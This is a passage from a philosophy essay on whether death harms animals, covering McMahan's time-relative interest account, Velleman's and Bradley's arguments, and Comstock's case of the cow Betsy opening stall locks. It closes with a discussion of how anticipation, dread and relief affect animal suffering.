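McMahan agrees that death is bad mainly because it deprives an individual of a good future, but he denies that the value of that future alone determines how bad the death is. If it did, the worst time to die would be immediately after beginning to exist. Most people do not think that destroying a sperm and an egg just before they fuse is a significant loss, so it is hard to believe that the death of a newly fertilised egg a moment later is worse for its victim than the death of a twenty-year-old.

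McMahan's solution is to consider how closely the individual at the time of death is connected to the one who would have enjoyed the future. Psychological links such as memories, desires and intentions make up this connection. He calls this the time-relative interest account. It changes Bradley's first premise, because the effect on lifetime well-being no longer determines how bad a death is.

Two of McMahan's cases show what difference this makes. In each, an animal is about to die painlessly and someone could save it. In Suffering Now, it would suffer moderately for a few days, feel neither good nor bad for five years, and then have ten very happy years. In Suffering Later, it would be moderately happy for a few days, then have five neutral years followed by a few weeks of intense suffering. McMahan gives no figures, but suppose that the animal's connection to itself over the next few days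 is 0.9, and to itself more than five years later 0.1. With invented values for the good and bad periods, the totals are:

| Case | Next few days | After five years | Plain total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering Now | −6 | +40 | +34 | −5.4 + 4 = −1.4 |
| Suffering Later | +5 | −30 | −25 | 4.5 − 3 = +1.5 |

The discounted totals imply that one should let the first animal die and save the second. McMahan finds it counterintuitive that one should save the second, since the rest of its life would contain much more suffering than happiness.

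In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, Harman (2011) raised a related objection using the example of a horse called Tommy. Without surgery, Tommy will live comfortably for five years and then suffer horribly for several months before he dies. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then live healthily for another fifteen years. Harman thinks that the surgery is clearly better for Tommy, but that the account implies that he should not have it. McMahan replies that Tommy will be alive in five years whatever his owner decides, so his strong interest at that time in not suffering counts in full. The difficulty arises only when one option is for the animal to die now, because the choice then determines whether it will have later interests.

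To deal with Suffering Later, McMahan adds a view that many people hold about having children, that a child's expected misery is a reason not to have it but its expected happiness alone is not a reason to have it. He argues that an animal with no connection to its later self is like an animal that does not yet exist. Its future suffering is therefore a reason to let it die, and its future happiness can offset that suffering but is not a reason to keep it alive. This gives the right answer in Suffering Later. In Suffering Now, it implies that we may either save the unconnected animal or let it die. If the animal has some connection to its future, the account may still favour letting it die, which McMahan concedes seems implausible.

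A present-bound animal may still be connected to its future in McMahan's sense. It has no intentions about next week, but it may use next week what it learns today, as an ant does when it returns to a feeding place it found days earlier. It is unclear how much such a connection should count, since a mouse that finds the oats again may have kept only a record of where they are, with no memory of finding them. McMahan suspects that only much simpler animals are entirely unconnected, and he ranks pigs above cows and cows above chickens. That ranking is an estimate, not an experimental result. Bradley points out that even if the ranking is right, McMahan's account implies that a cow's death is less bad than a person's but still harmful.

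### Good moments that do not add up

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, rejects Bradley's second premise. He thinks a cow can have good moments but these do not add up to a good life, so death cannot lower the value of its life.

He first argues that two people's lives can contain equally good moments and still differ in value because of how their events are related. For instance, he thinks it is better to repair a troubled marriage than to start again with someone else, even if one would be equally happy at every moment either way, because the earlier effort then contributes to the later happiness. So adding up how well off a person was at each moment does not give the value of their life.

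A person can consider their life as a whole, but Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care whether it has one good day or two. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that cannot care about it. It follows that a series of good days is not good for the cow, although each moment may be. Nor is the cow badly off at any moment after its death, since it no longer exists. Velleman concludes that death cannot harm a cow, although it can spoil a person's life story.

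Bradley replies that if extended periods have no value for a cow, a future of constant torture is no worse for it than a happy one. Velleman can still say that each moment of torture is bad. But he cannot say that the cow would be better off overall with the happy future, or that a vet helps a lame cow by giving it a painful injection that spares it weeks of pain.

Bradley also thinks the argument overlooks that a life can be good because its parts are good. The happiness of a school class is good because each child's happiness is good, although the class cannot care about anything. In the same way, a cow's good days could make its life good without the cow caring about its life. Perhaps the shape of a life can matter only to a creature that can care about its whole life, as the repaired marriage matters to a person, but a life can also be good in other ways.

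Velleman argued that anyone who adds up a cow's good moments must first decide how to combine them, and that nothing in the cow's point of view supports one method over another. Two good days might be worth twice as much as one, or less than twice as much if the second adds little to the first. This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact total, but some comparisons don't require one. If every day of one future is pleasant and every day of another is agonising, any sensible method will favour the first. The claim that a long pleasant life is better than a short one is less secure, because it also assumes that extra good days make a life better when the alternative is no more days. That assumption seems reasonable, but the comparison between pleasant and agonising futures does not prove it.

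Story argues in *The Badness of Death for Sociable Cattle* that the effect on lifetime well-being is only part of what makes death bad for cattle.

### What a cow looks forward to

Singer and Velleman both rely on assumptions about what animals can think, which Comstock challenges for cattle. His main example is a video of a cow he calls Betsy, whose head is locked in a stall at a feeding trough. A boy throws a tub of feed in front of a cow two stalls away. Betsy stretches for it but cannot reach. She then opens her own lock with her horn, backs out, and opens her neighbour's lock with her tongue. After the neighbour leaves, Betsy unlocks the next cow in the same way, enters its stall and pulls the tub towards herself. The sequence takes at least twenty seconds.

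Comstock thinks Betsy has what he calls intuitive prospection, meaning she anticipates or pursues something without deliberating about it. He finds no sign that she pictures herself in the future or thinks of her life as a story. But when her first attempt fails, she stops pushing and tries something else, which he takes as evidence of beliefs and desires. He concludes that cattle can look dozens of seconds ahead.

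The video is good evidence that Betsy kept pursuing the feed as her situation changed, but it doesn't show that she foresaw any of the steps. Each lock was in front of her when she opened it, and she may have learned earlier that opening a lock makes a neighbour move. The video shows only one cow, and it doesn't show how she learned to open locks. Comstock's example of intuitive prospection is wanting a raspberry and walking unthinkingly to the refrigerator, which a present-bound animal could also do.

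Comstock hoped to support his case with evidence from the brain, but he knew of no brain-imaging studies of cattle, so he made predictions from other mammals. In rats, damage to one pathway slows the pursuit of rewards, while damage to another makes the animal less willing to work harder for a larger reward. If cattle turn out to have both pathways, this would help explain how Betsy could stop pushing and try the lock, but it would not show that she represented eating from the tub as a future event.

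He concludes only that nobody can deny cattle a right to life on the ground that they take no interest in the future, not that they have such a right. Even if Betsy cannot represent the future, she has an interest in getting the feed, so this reply has some force against Singer. It has less force against Velleman, because wanting something for twenty seconds is very different from caring how one's whole life goes.

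Comstock also compares Betsy with Brooke Greenberg, a young woman with a rare developmental disorder who never spoke and whose mental development remained below that of a one-year-old. He describes her pushing her walker down a school corridor towards her classroom, and says he sees no morally relevant difference between her way of looking ahead and a cow's. Singer accepts that if animals are replaceable because of how their minds work, so are people at a similar mental level. He imagines parents having their children cloned to provide organs. The clones have the minds of infants and live happily, apart from other people, until someone kills them painlessly. Singer says it is hard to accept replaceability for animals while condemning this practice. Someone who finds the practice appalling therefore has a reason to doubt that thinking about the future is what makes death a loss.

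### Dread and relief

Suppose the woman replaces her trap with one that catches mice alive, planning to release them in the morning. The mouse cannot have spent the evening dreading the trap. Once caught, it also cannot be calmed by the prospect of release, as a person stuck in a lift overnight might be if she knew that an engineer was coming at seven.

*Anticipation and memory as criteria for special welfare consideration* argues that anticipating or remembering distress can greatly increase human suffering, and proposes using evidence of both abilities to decide which animals need special consideration. This suggests that an injury is worse for an animal that can foresee pain. Hoerl quotes Nietzsche's similar thought that people envy grazing cattle because the animals are "neither melancholy nor bored". But Nietzsche also describes the cattle as tied to the displeasure of the moment. An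 animal that cannot think beyond its pain cannot comfort itself with the thought that the pain will end.

An animal that does not represent its future can still feel fear. If a rat has repeatedly heard a tone just before a shock, the tone can frighten it without any thought of what is coming. The smell of a vet's waiting room might also frighten a dog that is only there to be weighed, and its owner cannot reassure it by explaining this. The animal is spared dread only when nothing around or inside it sets off a learned fear. It can feel better as soon as a pain stops, and a familiar voice may calm it while the pain lasts, but it cannot take comfort in expecting the pain to stop.

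Whether the animal or the person suffers more therefore depends on the case. A person may worry for weeks about an injection that hurts for a second, and so suffer much more than an animal given the same injection. But if Harman's horse has his surgery, he will spend two weeks in pain without knowing that he will recover, whereas a human patient would know what the pain was for. A person with a painful illness that will never improve may foresee plenty to dread and little to hope for.

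The evidence on whether animals experience remembered and anticipated pains as painful is indirect. *Internally Triggered Experiences of Hedonic Valence in Nonhuman Animals* examines this question and reviews findings that when activity in the hippocampus represents past or possible experiences, brain areas involved in reward and fear are active too. One would expect this if a rat found it unpleasant to recall a place where it had been hurt. But the same activity might only make the rat readier to avoid the place, without distressing it. And if the rat does feel distress, it might be reliving an old pain without expecting a new one.

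A behavioural test of relief would face a similar difficulty. Researchers could always turn on a light five minutes before an animal's pain stopped, and see whether the light calmed the animal. If it did, the animal might be expecting the pain to end, or the light might have become pleasant through repeated pairing with relief, much as the stone in Lind's model became attractive through its connection with food.
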